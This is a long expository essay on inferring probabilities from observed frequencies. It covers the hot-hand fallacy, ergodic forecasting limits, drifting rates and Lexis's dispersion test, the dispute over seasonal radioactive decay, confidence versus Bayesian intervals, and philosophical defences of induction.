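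The Cornell analysis averaged one figure per player in the same way. If a player makes each of 100 shots independently with probability 1/2, the success rate after three hits will on average be about 8 percentage points lower than the rate after three misses. The Cornell players' average success rate was about 4 points higher after three hits than after three misses. After correcting each player's figures for this bias, Miller and Sanjurjo put the average gap at 13 points, with a standard error of 4.7 points. For comparison, they note that the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 season of the National Basketball Association (NBA) was 12 points above the median one.

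The same bias can mislead anyone who estimates a next-trial probability from what followed similar streaks in a short record. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the proportion of heads immediately after five heads in a row averages only 0.35, which a person could easily mistake for proof that tails was "due".

It is less clear how many of the Cornell players were streaky. Ritzwoller and Romano used permutation tests and, after adjusting for having tested 26 players, found consistent evidence against independence for only one, listed as Shooter 109. He missed his first nine shots. Shortly afterwards he made 16 out of 17, missed 15 out of 18, and then made 16 in a row. Without him, only one of their eight tests of the whole group remained significant at the 5% level.

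This doesn't show that the other 25 had no hot hand, because the experiment was too small to detect a moderate one. Suppose half of all players shoot 3.8 percentage points better than usual after three hits in a row and 3.8 points worse after three misses, which Ritzwoller and Romano consider a generous guess. By their formula, an experiment would need about 17,000 shots to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, and the Cornell experiment had 2,515.

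Later work has strengthened the case for some hot hand. Miller and Sanjurjo (2024), in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, found strong evidence of it across four controlled experiments, and in the same individuals six months apart. Expert observers could also predict which shooters would get the hottest. For free throws, *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026) describes a study by Jeremy Arkes in which making one throw raised the probability of making the next by 2 to 3 percentage points.

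In ordinary play, defenders may guard a successful shooter more closely, and the shooter may attempt harder shots. Pelechrinis and Winston (2022), in *The hot hand in the wild*, used about 400,000 NBA shots to estimate the difficulty of each attempt, then examined 153 frequent shooters. At each streak length from one to four hits, at least 24 of these players shot significantly better than the difficulty of their shots predicted, compared with about eight expected by chance. But the average player's success rate after a streak was 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points lower than predicted. A forecaster who raised every player's probability after a streak would therefore do worse, on average, than one who considered only the difficulty of the shot.

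The cause of the streaks is also uncertain. Yaari and Eisenmann (2011), in *The Hot (Invisible?) Hand*, found non-random patterns in five NBA seasons of free throws and suspected that players have better and worse periods. On that view, a player's underlying success rate changes over time, without one hit causing the next. Recent results would be useful to a forecaster whether or not hits cause further hits.

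All of these effects are small compared with the chain's. If the corrected Cornell gap of 13 points is split evenly around 50%, a player's overall percentage is off by 6 or 7 points as the probability of a hit after three straight hits or three straight misses. For a player who makes half of all shots, only about a quarter of shots follow such a streak. The loss of information is also small. If a player shoots 3.8 points better after any hit and 3.8 points worse after any miss, the correlation between neighbouring shots is 0.076, and 100 shots give about as much information as 86 independent ones. For someone as streaky as Shooter 109, the equivalent is about 45.

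### What no forecasting rule can learn

A forecaster who doubts that trials are independent might make a weaker assumption, such as that the series is stationary and *ergodic*. In an ergodic series, the frequency of every pattern in a single endless run equals its probability. The chain and the alternating pin are both stationary and ergodic. Tosses of a pin drawn from the box of mixed pins are not ergodic, because the proportion settles at either 0.5 or 0.7, depending on which pin was drawn.

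Under these assumptions, the observed proportion still converges to the long-run rate, by a theorem of George Birkhoff. The forecaster can also estimate the probability of success given, say, the last five results, by finding every earlier occurrence of the same five in the same order and taking the proportion that were followed by a success. Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998) explain in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series* that this estimate converges to the correct probability for any fixed number of past results; for the chain, one past result is enough.

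In other series, the next-trial probability depends on the whole record, and no forecasting rule is guaranteed to approach it. For any rule, there is a stationary and ergodic series of successes and failures for which, with probability at least 1/8, the forecasts repeatedly miss the true next-trial probability by 1/4 or more, however long the record grows. David Bailey and Boris Ryabko each arrived at this result, but Bailey never published his proof and Ryabko published only a sketch, so Györfi and colleagues wrote out a simplified version in full.

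The proof uses a hidden counter. From 0 the counter always moves to 1 and then to 2. From 2 upwards, a fair coin flip determines on each trial whether the counter goes up by one or falls back to 0. The forecaster sees only whether each trial is a success or a failure. The numbers 0 and 1 produce failures, and all even numbers from 2 upwards produce successes. An opponent who knows the forecasting rule chooses in advance the result for each odd number from 3 upwards.

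Suppose the record begins with the counter at 0. The forecaster can then work out where the counter is at every stage before it first reaches a new odd number. When it reaches 20 for the first time, it will next go either to 21 or back to 0, with equal probability. The probability of success on the next trial is 1/2 if 21 produces a success, and 0 if 21 produces a failure, since 0 also produces a failure. The forecaster cannot tell from the record which is true, because the counter has never been at 21.

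The opponent has worked out whether the rule's forecast at this point is more likely than not to be below 1/4. If it is, the opponent makes a counter value of 21 produce a success, so the true probability is 1/2. Otherwise the opponent makes it produce a failure, so the true probability is 0. Either way, the forecast is wrong by at least 1/4 in at least half of the possible histories. The same happens when the counter first reaches 22, 24 and every later even number. The figure of 1/8 is this half multiplied by 1/4, the probability that the counter starts at 0.

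The opponent builds a different series for each rule, so the theorem does not show that one series defeats everybody. Someone who knew what all the odd numbers produced could give the correct probability every time.

The guaranteed errors also become very rare. The counter takes about a million trials, on average, to reach 20 for the first time, and about four times as many to reach 22. Györfi and colleagues point out that some methods converge in a weaker sense, in which the probability of a large error on any given trial shrinks towards zero as the record grows. The theorem therefore matters less to a forecaster who can tolerate occasional large errors than to one who needs them to stop.

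V'yugin notes, citing Ulrich Krengel, that even when the observed proportion converges, there is no general guarantee of how quickly. Suppose only one shake of the lidded box in 10,000 is vigorous. The series is still stationary and ergodic with a long-run rate of 0.62, but there is about a 90% chance that all 1,000 results in the record are copies of the first. An error margin for the rate therefore also requires an assumption about how quickly the influence of past results fades. Such assumptions are called mixing conditions, and Györfi and colleagues describe them as plausible but difficult to check.

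## A rate that does not change

The swapped pins in the lidded box had independent throws but no stable rate. A rate can also change gradually. Suppose wear alters a pin's shape, so that its probability of landing point up climbs steadily from 0.42 on the first throw to 0.82 on the thousandth. The pin will land point up about 620 times, as would a pin whose rate stayed at 0.62. But the probability that it lands point up on the next throw is about 0.82.

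### What a proportion estimates

Bernoulli proved that when every trial has the same probability of success, the observed proportion of successes approaches that probability. In 1837 Siméon Denis Poisson extended this result to trials with different probabilities, and coined the name "law of large numbers" for his theorem. If the trials are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the proportion of successes will probably be close to the average of those probabilities, and closer still as n grows.

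Chance errors largely cancel over many trials. A trial with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. The variances of independent trials add, so the variance of the proportion of successes in n trials is at most 1/(4n). For 1,000 throws, the standard deviation is therefore at most 0.016, however much the individual probabilities differ.

A similar result holds even if the trials influence one another and the process is not stationary. In *One Probability, Two Roles*, Lu (2026) considers the probability of success on each trial given everything that happened before it. With probability one, the gap between the observed proportion of successes and the average of these probabilities shrinks to zero as the number of trials grows.

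The proportion is therefore good evidence about the average probability of the trials in the record, but the next trial isn't one of them. If the rate is stable, the next trial's probability equals that average. The climbing pin's rate is changing, and the probability for its next throw is 0.20 above the average.

### One pin and the whole box

Even with a stable rate, the long-run proportion of successes can differ from the probability of success on a throw. Before the draw, a pin from the mixed box has a 0.6 probability of success on each throw, but its own long-run proportion will settle at 0.5 or 0.7. The process is stationary but not ergodic. Birkhoff's theorem still guarantees that the proportion settles, but without ergodicity the limit can depend on a chance outcome at the start, such as which pin was drawn.

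The average over pins therefore differs from the average over time for any one pin. If the next throw will use a freshly drawn pin, the right probability is about 0.6. A million throws of one pin give the rate for only that pin and, as Lu points out, a single long-run frequency is just one observation from the distribution of such frequencies. A pin's own record soon matters far more than the box's average if the next throw will use the same pin.

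Someone who throws 1,000 different pins once each will get a proportion near 0.6, but won't learn whether the pins differ, because the results would look the same if every pin had a rate of 0.6.

### Lexis's test

In the 1870s the German economist Wilhelm Lexis devised a way to check whether a rate had stayed the same. He divided the record into batches and compared the spread in their proportions of successes with the spread that chance alone would produce. If the trials are independent and the rate r is stable, the proportions in batches of m trials have a standard deviation of √[r(1 − r)/m], which is 0.0485 for a rate of 0.62 and batches of 100.

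Lexis divided the actual standard deviation by this binomial figure. A stable rate would produce a ratio near 1. He called the dispersion "supernormal" if the ratio was well above 1 and "subnormal" if it was well below. When he tried the test on official statistics, the proportion of boys among births varied about as much as the formula predicts, but most other series varied far more.

The climbing pin's average probability rises from 0.44 in the first of ten 100-throw batches to 0.80 in the last. The ten batch averages have a standard deviation of 0.115, and chance variation within the batches raises the standard deviation of the observed proportions to about 0.124. The ratio is 0.124/0.0485, or about 2.6. A pin with a stable rate would give a ratio above 1.5 less than 2% of the time.

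Now suppose that the probability alternates between 0.32 and 0.92 from one throw to the next. Every batch of 100 then has 50 throws of each kind and an expected proportion of 0.62, so the batches differ only by chance. They also differ less than they would with a stable rate. The variance of a single throw is 0.218 when the probability is 0.32 and only 0.074 when it is 0.92, which averages 0.146, compared with 0.236 for a constant probability of 0.62. The ratio is therefore about 0.79. More generally, if the probabilities in each batch have mean r and variance v, the variance of the batch's proportion is

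[r(1 − r) − v]/m.

Unequal probabilities within a batch reduce the spread, while differences between batches increase it. If both occur in the same record, the two effects can cancel and leave a ratio near 1.

Ten batches are too few to detect the alternating pin, because a stable rate gives a ratio of 0.79 or less about one time in five. Much smaller batches work better. If the statistician divides the 1,000 throws into 500 pairs, about 65% of the alternating pin's pairs will contain one success and one failure, compared with 47% for a stable rate. But pairs are nearly useless for detecting the climbing pin, because they give a ratio of only 1.03. The statistician therefore needs some idea of how quickly the rate might be changing before choosing a batch size.

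A high ratio doesn't show how the rate changed. Shuffling the climbing pin's ten batches leaves the ratio at 2.6, although a steady climb and a random jumble lead to different forecasts, so the batches are worth plotting in order. A high ratio also doesn't prove that the rate changed at all. The Markov chain with a long-run rate of 0.62 gives a ratio of about 2.9 because its long runs of successes and failures give some batches many more successes than others.

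Some variation in the rate affects neither the expected ratio nor the forecast. If someone chooses with equal probability between two pins before each throw, one with a rate of 0.32 and the other 0.92, the expected ratio is 1. For anyone who cannot see which pin was chosen, 0.62 is the right probability for every throw.

### How far back to look

Bernoulli advised making new observations when new diseases appear, but this leaves open how many old observations to discard. A forecaster who counts more past trials gets a less noisy estimate, but the rate being estimated may be out of date.

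The climbing pin's rate rises by 0.0004 per throw, so its average over the last w throws lags behind the rate for the next throw by about 0.0002w. The table combines this lag with the standard deviation due to chance.

| Most recent throws counted | Lag behind the current rate | Standard deviation due to chance | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 125 | 0.025 | 0.036 | 0.044 |
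| 400 | 0.080 | 0.022 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.015 | 0.201 |

If the rate drifts by d per throw, the average squared error of the forecast is roughly

(dw/2)² + r(1 − r)/w,

which is smallest when w is the cube root of 2r(1 − r)/d². For this pin that is about 125 throws. Anyone who used all 1,000 would do more than four times as badly, despite having eight times as much data. If the drift were eight times as fast, the best window would be a quarter as long.

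To use the formula, the thrower has to know how fast the rate is drifting. Measuring a slow drift takes a long record, and the drift could speed up or stop in that time. If the thrower knew that the climb was a straight line, fitting a line to all 1,000 results would typically give an estimate within about 0.03 of the current rate, which is better than any window. But that line would pass a probability of 1 after another 450 throws, so the climb has to level off, and the thrower has no data on when.

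After a sudden change, such as the swap in the lidded box, the window should start at the change. But the thrower may not know when the swap happened, or whether there was one.

### Frequencies that never settle

A proportion can also never settle. Suppose someone throws two pins in alternating sessions, each twice as long as the last. One pin has a rate of 0.42 and the other 0.82. By the end of each session, about two thirds of all the throws have been with the current pin, so the overall proportion keeps swinging between about 0.55 and 0.69.

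Poisson's law still holds here because the proportion stays close to the average of the probabilities, but that average never settles. In a similar construction, Lu proves that a forecaster can give the correct probability on every trial even though the proportion has no limit. In another, a program that learns from rewards causes the swings by switching between two actions.

Ivanenko and Labkovsky (2012), in *On regularities of mass random phenomena*, start from a remark by Andrei Kolmogorov, who laid down the modern axioms of probability, that there is no general reason to expect unpredictable phenomena to obey probabilistic laws. They propose describing a series like that of the two pins by a set of probabilities containing every value to which the proportion keeps returning, in this case the whole range from 0.55 to 0.69. They recommend judging a decision by its worst average loss over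 the set. Under this rule, someone offered the chance to pay 0.60 before every throw and receive 1 if it succeeds should decline, because the average result will repeatedly fall to a loss of about 0.05 per throw.

This rule is sensible for someone committing to bet on every throw, but less useful for a single bet on the next throw. For someone who knows which pin is in use, the probability of success is either 0.42 or 0.82, and neither number is in the set.

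### Do radioactive decay rates change with the seasons?

Radioactive decay is perhaps the best candidate for a perfectly stable rate. Physicists generally treat a nucleus of a given isotope as having a constant probability of decaying in the next second, apart from slight effects of pressure and strong electromagnetic fields on some kinds of decay. Even a small sample contains an enormous number of nuclei, so a detector can pick up changes in the rate far smaller than anyone could find by throwing pins.

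In *Evidence for Correlations Between Nuclear Decay Rates and Earth-Sun Distance* (2008), Jenkins, Fischbach and colleagues argued that decay rates vary over the year. They used silicon-32 counts made at Brookhaven National Laboratory between 1982 and 1986, and radium-226 counts from a 15-year experiment at the PTB, Germany's national measurement institute. Both sets of counts were about 0.3% higher when the Earth was closest to the Sun than when it was farthest away. The researchers suggested that solar neutrinos or some unknown solar field might be affecting the nuclei. They thought the weather was an unlikely explanation because the two laboratories have different climates.

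The researchers calculated a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ that the silicon data would match the Earth's distance from the Sun so well by chance. This rules out chance, but a detector that responds to the seasons could still explain the match. The calculation also treats the data points as independent. When the researchers smoothed the same data by averaging five neighbouring points at a time, the probability fell to 1 × 10⁻²⁹. Smoothing adds no information, but it makes neighbouring points share data, so there are fewer independent observations than the formula assumes.

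Within months, Norman, Browne and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence Against Correlations Between Nuclear Decay Rates and Earth-Sun Distance*, re-examined data from three of their own older experiments. Each had measured two isotopes with the same detector, so taking the ratio of the two counts cancelled most changes in the detector. They found no annual oscillation, and put upper limits on its size of 0.06%, 0.024% and 0.004% in the three experiments. For comparison, a total swing of 0.3% is an oscillation of 0.15% either side of the average. They also noted that the annual variation in the German radium counts had disappeared when the original experimenters took the ratio of europium-154 to radium-226.

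A ratio would also hide a real effect if the Sun changed both decay rates by the same percentage at the same time. Norman and colleagues thought this very unlikely for isotopes that decay in different ways. The silicon counts in the 2008 claim were themselves ratios to chlorine-36 counts, so any solar effect in them could not have been the same for all isotopes.

Bergeson, Peatross and Ware (2016), in *Precision long-term measurements of beta-decay-rate ratios in a controlled environment*, tried to eliminate seasonal changes in laboratory conditions. They put five isotopes and four Geiger counters in a sealed chamber, held the temperature and pressure nearly constant, and measured for over a year. None of the ten ratios between the isotopes' decay rates varied by more than 0.01%. They also analysed each isotope separately, after subtracting the slow drift of the detectors, and got a limit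 of about 0.006%. This second limit is weaker evidence than it looks, because they subtracted the drift using a curve that they admit has little physical basis.

The most extensive evidence comes from *Evidence against solar influence on nuclear decay constants* (Pommé, Stroh and colleagues, 2016), which collected more than 60 sets of measurements from 14 laboratories. These were counts of individual sources, so a shared solar effect could not cancel out. In the most stable sets, any annual oscillation was below a limit of 0.0006% to 0.008%, depending on the isotope. Other sets did oscillate, but the size of the oscillation and the time of year it peaked differed between instruments. For example, when eight detectors in Belgium measured the same source of americium and europium, the size of the oscillation differed between detectors but was similar for both isotopes in any one detector. At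 the PTB, the oscillation in the radium measurements fell from 0.083% to 0.016% after the laboratory replaced the instrument that measured the current.

In *Test of Nuclear Decay Rate Variation due to an Antineutrino Flux* (2021), Liu, Koltick and colleagues tested the neutrino explanation more directly. They placed manganese-54 and caesium-137 6.5 metres from a nuclear reactor in Tennessee. Switching the reactor on and off changed the antineutrino flow several hundred times as much as the solar neutrino flow changes over a year. Neither decay rate changed measurably, with uncertainties of about 0.0015%.

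Supporters of the effect have not conceded. McDuffie, Graham and colleagues (2020), three of whom also signed the 2008 claim, list many results on each side in *Anomalies in Radioactive Decay Rates* and say that it is difficult to draw firm conclusions about the cause of the fluctuations. But the results showing a constant rate deserve more weight. A single faulty detector can make a constant rate look seasonal, whereas faults in many different instruments would have to cancel a real seasonal change almost exactly for the rate to look constant to within a few thousandths of a percent.

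Later work has also identified a likely source of measurement error. *On the interpretation of annual oscillations* (2021) matches changes in silicon-32 and chlorine-36 counts to humidity and temperature, which affect how efficiently a Geiger counter detects particles. *Air humidity and annual oscillations in 90Sr/90Y and 60Co decay rate measurements* (2022) gives a similar explanation for strontium and cobalt.

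New claims and tests continue to appear. *Evidence of Space weather in Radon Decay* (2023) links changes in radon counts in Israel to solar activity. Fenyvesi, Barnaföldi and Kiss (2024), in *Decay rate measurements with a 137Cs radioisotope source*, describe an underground experiment in Hungary with six months of data, half an annual cycle. Broggini, Di Carlo and colleagues (2026), in *RadioAxion results on the search for axion dark matter under Gran Sasso*, found no oscillation above about 0.001% in americium-241 in an underground Italian laboratory. Their test covered periods of up to 18 days, so it could not detect seasonal changes, but they cite earlier measurements there that ruled out annual oscillations above a few thousandths of a percent in several isotopes.

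The original claim of a 0.3% seasonal swing is therefore very probably wrong. No experiment can show that a rate is exactly constant, but for the best-measured isotopes any annual change is too small to matter in almost any forecast.

### Blaming the conditions

When the count oscillated, both sides in the decay dispute looked for something else that had changed. Vervoort's *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) uses this habit to defend a version of von Mises's frequency view against the objection that frequencies do not always settle. Suppose a magnetic field measures 0.5 tesla many times and then starts to measure 0.7. Physicists would suspect that the conditions had changed or the instrument had gone wrong, rather than conclude that the field had never had a definite strength. Likewise, Vervoort argues, a shift in a frequency shows that the conditions have changed, and does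 not refute the principle that frequencies settle when conditions stay the same.

The French mathematician Émile Borel made a similar argument in a passage that Ivanenko and Labkovsky quote. He wrote that if a frequency keeps fluctuating over a very large number of trials, the probability itself must be changing, as the probability of death has changed with progress in medicine.

This defence may make the principle impossible to test. Vervoort counts conditions as identical insofar as they produce a stable distribution of results. If a frequency fails to settle, the conditions were not identical by this definition, so no record could be a counterexample.

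More specific claims can still fail. If a physicist writes down a procedure and predicts that the frequency will settle to within 0.01, other people can follow the procedure and find that it doesn't. In Vervoort's example, oil droplets bounce across a vibrating film of oil. The frequency with which a droplet passes through a given region settles only for narrow ranges of droplet size and vibration, and a slight movement of air can disturb it. He also accepts that some frequencies may not settle in practice. For example, a new vaccine can change the number of patients in a hospital, and climate change can alter how often it rains.

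Blaming the conditions is also reasonable when someone can check the suspected cause separately. Researchers at the PTB did this when they replaced an instrument and found that the oscillation shrank. If someone says only that "something must have changed", there is no specific cause to check.

Vervoort's reply is little help to the pin thrower for the next throw. The thrower needs to know now whether throw 1,001 will take place under the same conditions as the others, but nobody can apply Vervoort's criterion until more results have come in.

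### Why a stable past does not guarantee a stable future

Suppose the pin's record passes every test for a stable rate. One hypothesis is that the rate is always 0.62. Another is that it is 0.62 for the first 1,000 throws and 0.30 afterwards. Both give the same probability to any record of those 1,000 throws, so by Bayes's theorem the record leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the thrower thought the first hypothesis 500 times as probable as the second before starting, it is still 500 times as probable after the 1,000th throw.

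The record counts against many other hypotheses, such as a steady climb in the rate from 0.42 to 0.82. But however long the record gets, there is always another hypothesis on which the rate changes just after the record ends.

If every throw has the same chance of bending a pin, then a pin that has survived 1,000 throws unbent will probably survive another. The 1,000 throws are good evidence that the chance is small, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1,001/1,002 that the next throw leaves the pin unbent. But past trials can change the chance. A paper clip that someone has bent back and forth 20 times without breaking is more likely to break on the next bend than a new one, because each bend weakens the metal.

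The thrower might appeal to what engineers know about steel. That knowledge also comes from past observations, and using it assumes that steel will go on behaving as it has. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that justifying such an assumption by its past success is circular, since the justification relies on the same assumption.

People can still have good reasons to think a change on throw 1,001 is improbable. Nobody is planning to bend the pin, and reaching a particular count of throws does not change the steel. But these reasons come from what the thrower knows about pins and people, and they would be just as good if the record had shown 400 successes instead of 620.

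## How well a finite record fixes the long-run rate

Suppose that the throws of the pin are independent and that its success rate never changes. Anyone who knew the long-run rate could then use it as the probability of success on the next throw. But the thrower has only a record of 620 successes in 1,000 throws, which fixes the rate approximately.

### From a known rate to a likely record

Seneta (2013), in *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers*, puts Bernoulli's theorem about the observed proportion in modern notation. Let p be the rate and X the number of successes in n trials. For any margin ε and any number c, however large, there is a number of trials beyond which

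P(|X/n − p| > ε) < 1/(c + 1).

The odds are then better than c to 1 that the proportion lies within ε of the rate.

Bernoulli also worked out how many trials are enough. For a pin with a rate of 0.62, his formula requires about 25,550 throws to make the odds better than 1,000 to 1 that the proportion is within 0.02 of the rate. Abraham de Moivre, who discovered the normal curve while working on the same problem, complained that Bernoulli and his nephew Nicolaus had found only "very wide limits". His own approximation of 1733 shows that about 6,400 throws are enough.

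Someone who doesn't know the rate can't put it into Bernoulli's formula. In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding published a bound that does without it:

P(|X/n − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting ε to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives 18,445 throws, which guarantees an error under 0.01 with 95% probability. The table compares this number with the results of other methods.

| Method | Throws needed for an error under 0.01 with probability 95% |
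|---|---|
| Bernoulli's formula, for a rate of 0.62 | 70,200 |
| Bienaymé–Chebyshev inequality, which uses only the variance | 50,000 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 18,445 |
| Normal approximation, for the least favourable rate (0.5) | 9,604 |

The normal approximation is the most realistic of these, but Hoeffding's inequality holds exactly for every rate and every number of throws. With 1,000 throws, it guarantees a margin of 0.043. Halving that margin would take four times as many throws.

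### From the record back to the rate

All of these results give the probability of various records for a given rate, but the thrower has a record and wants to infer the rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls reasoning from a known cause to its likely effects "direct inference", and the thrower's task the "inverse" problem.

If the observed proportion is within 0.043 of the true rate, then the true rate is within 0.043 of the observed proportion. So if throwers always draw an interval from 0.043 below their observed proportion to 0.043 above it, at least 95% of their intervals will contain the true rate. Statisticians call such an interval a *confidence interval*.

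A formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 gives a narrower interval. It includes every rate p for which the observed proportion in n trials is within 1.96 standard deviations of p, where the standard deviation is √[p(1 − p)/n]. For 620 successes in 1,000 trials, the interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.65. The figure 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, a convention that Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, trace to what the statistician R. A. Fisher found convenient. Bernoulli wanted magistrates to decide how much probability amounts to "moral certainty", and *The History of Moral Certainty as the Pre-History of Typicality* (2023) quotes him suggesting 99/100 or 999/1000. At 999/1000, the interval for the same record widens to about 0.57 to 0.67.

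The 95% describes how often the method succeeds, not necessarily the probability that this particular interval contains the rate. Suppose the thrower drew the pin from the mixed box, where every pin has a rate of 0.5 or 0.7, and it landed point up 665 times in 1,000. Wilson's interval runs from 0.635 to 0.694, which includes neither possible rate, so the thrower knows it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Ian Hacking's distinction between a statement that is "usually right" and one that is "credible on each occasion of use". Bernoulli's theorem supports only the claim that such intervals are usually right.

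Laplace's uniform density, combined with Bayes's theorem, gives probabilities for the rate itself. After k successes in n trials, the density for the rate θ is

[(n + 1)! / (k! (n − k)!)] θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

For 620 successes in 1,000, the middle 95% of this distribution also runs from about 0.59 to 0.65, but it now means that someone who started with Laplace's uniform opinion should be 95% confident that this pin's rate lies in that range. The person whose initial opinion corresponded to an urn with 50 balls of each colour would get an interval of about 0.58 to 0.64. With the mixed box and 665 successes, the thrower should be almost certain that the rate is 0.7.

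The Bayesian interval gives the thrower the kind of answer they wanted, but only after they supply an initial opinion. The confidence interval doesn't need one, but it can't give a next-trial probability by itself because it doesn't show how much weight to put on each rate inside it. When the record is long and the initial opinion is fairly open, the two intervals are so similar that many people read a confidence interval as if it were Bayesian. This does little harm with the ordinary pin but a lot with the mixed box.

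### No successes in 1,000 trials

Suppose the pin had never landed point up in 1,000 throws. The observed proportion would be zero, but the long-run rate could still be higher. A pin with a rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of producing the same record.

Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval from 0 to 0.38%. With Laplace's uniform prior, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.30%. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 4.3%, because it allows for the largest variance that any rate could produce. Laplace later devised an early confidence interval that calculates the margin from the observed proportion, as Seneta describes. It works well for 620 successes, but with no successes it gives a margin of zero, so the interval contains only a rate of zero.

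A record of 1,000 trials without a success puts the long-run rate close to zero, but it leaves the next-trial probability very uncertain in relative terms. The rule of succession gives 1/1,002. Starting, like Haldane, with an even chance of a universal law (here, that the trials never succeed) gives (1/1,002)², or about one in a million. If a success is a serious accident and someone plans a million more trials, the first estimate gives about 1,000 expected accidents and the second about one. The 1,000 trials can't settle which estimate is right.

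### The card game and the single deal

Uncertainty about a rate is easy to confuse with uncertainty about what will happen on one trial. In 2007 the forensic psychologist Stephen Hart and two colleagues argued that statistical tools for predicting violence were far too imprecise to use on individuals. They explained their reasoning with a card game, which Dawid quotes. A dealer shuffles an ordinary pack and deals one card, and the player wins unless it is a diamond. Over 10,000 deals, they wrote, the player can expect to win 75% of the time, with a 95% interval of 74–76%. The interval widens to 72–78% for 1,000 deals and 66–82% for 100. For a single deal, they gave an interval of "12–99%".

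But players of this game know the rate. Thirty-nine of the 52 cards win, so the probability of winning is 0.75 on every deal. The intervals for 100 deals or more describe how far the proportion of wins may stray from 0.75 by chance. On a single deal, the proportion can only be 0 or 1, and Dawid objects that no interval usefully describes this. The range of 12–99% is neither a set of plausible values for the probability nor a sensible forecast of the result.

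Hart and his colleagues got their range by putting n = 1 into Wilson's formula while keeping the proportion at 75%. They applied the same method to data on real offenders. In one risk category, 35% of 116 offenders committed further violence, which gave an interval of 27–44% for the group. With n = 1, the interval for an individual member became 3–91%, and they called the results for individuals "virtually meaningless".

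Imrey and Dawid point out that the reoffending rate in a sample of one person must be 0% or 100%, so it can't be 35%. The normal approximation behind the formula also fails for such small samples. If the true rate is 20%, the supposed 95% interval from a single trial contains it only 80% of the time. Their most important objection is that the formula estimates the group's rate whatever the value of n. Members of the group may well have different risks, but one outcome per person can't show whether they do, just as throwing 1,000 pins once each can't show whether the pins differ.

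For the pin, we can exactly separate uncertainty about the long-run rate from uncertainty about how the next throw will land given that rate. If the next throw counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then with Laplace's uniform prior and 1,000 past throws, the variance of the result is 0.2357. Uncertainty about the rate contributes only one part in 1,003 of that variance. A record of a million throws would remove nearly all of that contribution but leave the rest of the variance. The thrower still could not be sure which way the pin would land, but this would not make 0.62 an imprecise probability.

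### Reichenbach's rule

Even a million throws can't prove what the long-run rate is. A limit depends on what happens as the throws go on forever, so the first 1,000 make no difference to it. If the pin landed point up in 620 of the first 1,000 throws and 30% of the time after that, the overall proportion would be 0.3003 after another million throws and would keep falling towards 0.30. Leibniz put a similar difficulty to Bernoulli, comparing it to the infinitely many curves that pass through any finite set of points. Sheynin (2018), in *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay*, notes that more than half of one chapter of Bernoulli's book repeats passages from his letters to Leibniz.

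If the throws are independent and the rate is stable, a pin with a rate of 0.30 could still land point up 620 times or more in 1,000, but by Hoeffding's inequality the probability is less than 1 in 10⁸⁸. Without assumptions of this sort, there is no such probability to appeal to.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to defend the use of the observed proportion without them. His rule was to project the proportion seen so far and keep correcting it as results came in. If the proportion has a limit, then by definition there is some trial after which it stays within 0.01 of that limit, and likewise for any other margin. Anyone who follows the rule will therefore eventually be right to within that margin and stay right. If there is no limit, no method can find one, so the thrower has nothing to lose by using the rule. Reichenbach called such estimates "posits" and regarded them as decisions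 (Pincock 2021, *Reichenbach, Russell and Scientific Realism*). His argument doesn't require them to be probably true.

The main objection, according to *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, is that "eventually" may be far too late. The argument doesn't establish how soon the proportion gets close to its limit, so it implies nothing about the first 1,000 throws.

A more damaging objection is that many other rules also reach the limit. Suppose someone always adds 500 imaginary failures to the record before calculating the proportion. After 620 successes in 1,000 throws, this rule gives 620/1,500, or 0.41, instead of 0.62. The imaginary failures hardly matter after a million throws, and in the limit the two rules agree. Wesley Salmon, who defended Reichenbach, wanted to exclude rival rules by requiring the estimates for the possible outcomes to add up to 1. But this rule meets that requirement,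 since it gives 0.41 for point up and 0.59 for point down. Reichenbach's argument is therefore a reason to use some rule that converges, but not a reason to prefer 0.62 to 0.41 for the next throw.

### Williams's counting argument

In *The Ground of Induction* (1947), Donald Williams tried to justify the inference from a record by counting samples. David Stove later developed the argument, and Campbell and Franklin defend it in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction* (2004).

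Suppose people will throw the pin 100,000 times before it wears out. Williams would treat these throws as a finite population and consider every possible set of 1,000 of them. The great majority of these sets have nearly the same proportion of successes as the population, whatever that proportion is. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) gives a version of Hoeffding's inequality for samples of this kind, which implies that the proportion in at most 1.35% of the sets differs from the population's by 0.05 or more. This is a fact about counting sets, so it doesn't require the throws to be independent or the rate to be stable.

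The first 1,000 throws are one of these sets. Williams argued that since most sets resemble the population, this one probably does too. Resemblance is symmetric, so if 62% of the first 1,000 throws succeeded, then probably about 62% of all 100,000 will. The same reasoning leads someone drawing from a barrel of 99 red balls and one white ball to expect a red one.

Stove used samples of 250,000 to be sure that at least 99% of them would have a proportion within 0.01 of the population's. By Hoeffding's inequality, samples of about 26,500 are enough.

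Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, extends the argument from proportions to forecasts. A set of forecasts is *calibrated* if the stated probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. The error of one forecast is its stated probability minus the result, counted as 1 or 0, so it lies between −1 and 1. Take any finite population of forecasts and consider all the possible samples of d of them. Höltgen shows that the average error in a sample differs from the population's by ε or more, in a given direction, in at most a fraction

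exp(−dε²/2)

of the samples. For example, suppose the average error in the population is 0.2. A sample with an average error below 0.05 would make the forecaster look much better than they are. Höltgen writes that fewer than 10% of samples of 200 are this misleading, but ε is 0.15 here, so the formula gives exp(−2.25), or 10.5%. It takes 205 forecasts to get below 10%. For samples of 500, the bound is 0.36%, in line with his figure of 0.4%.

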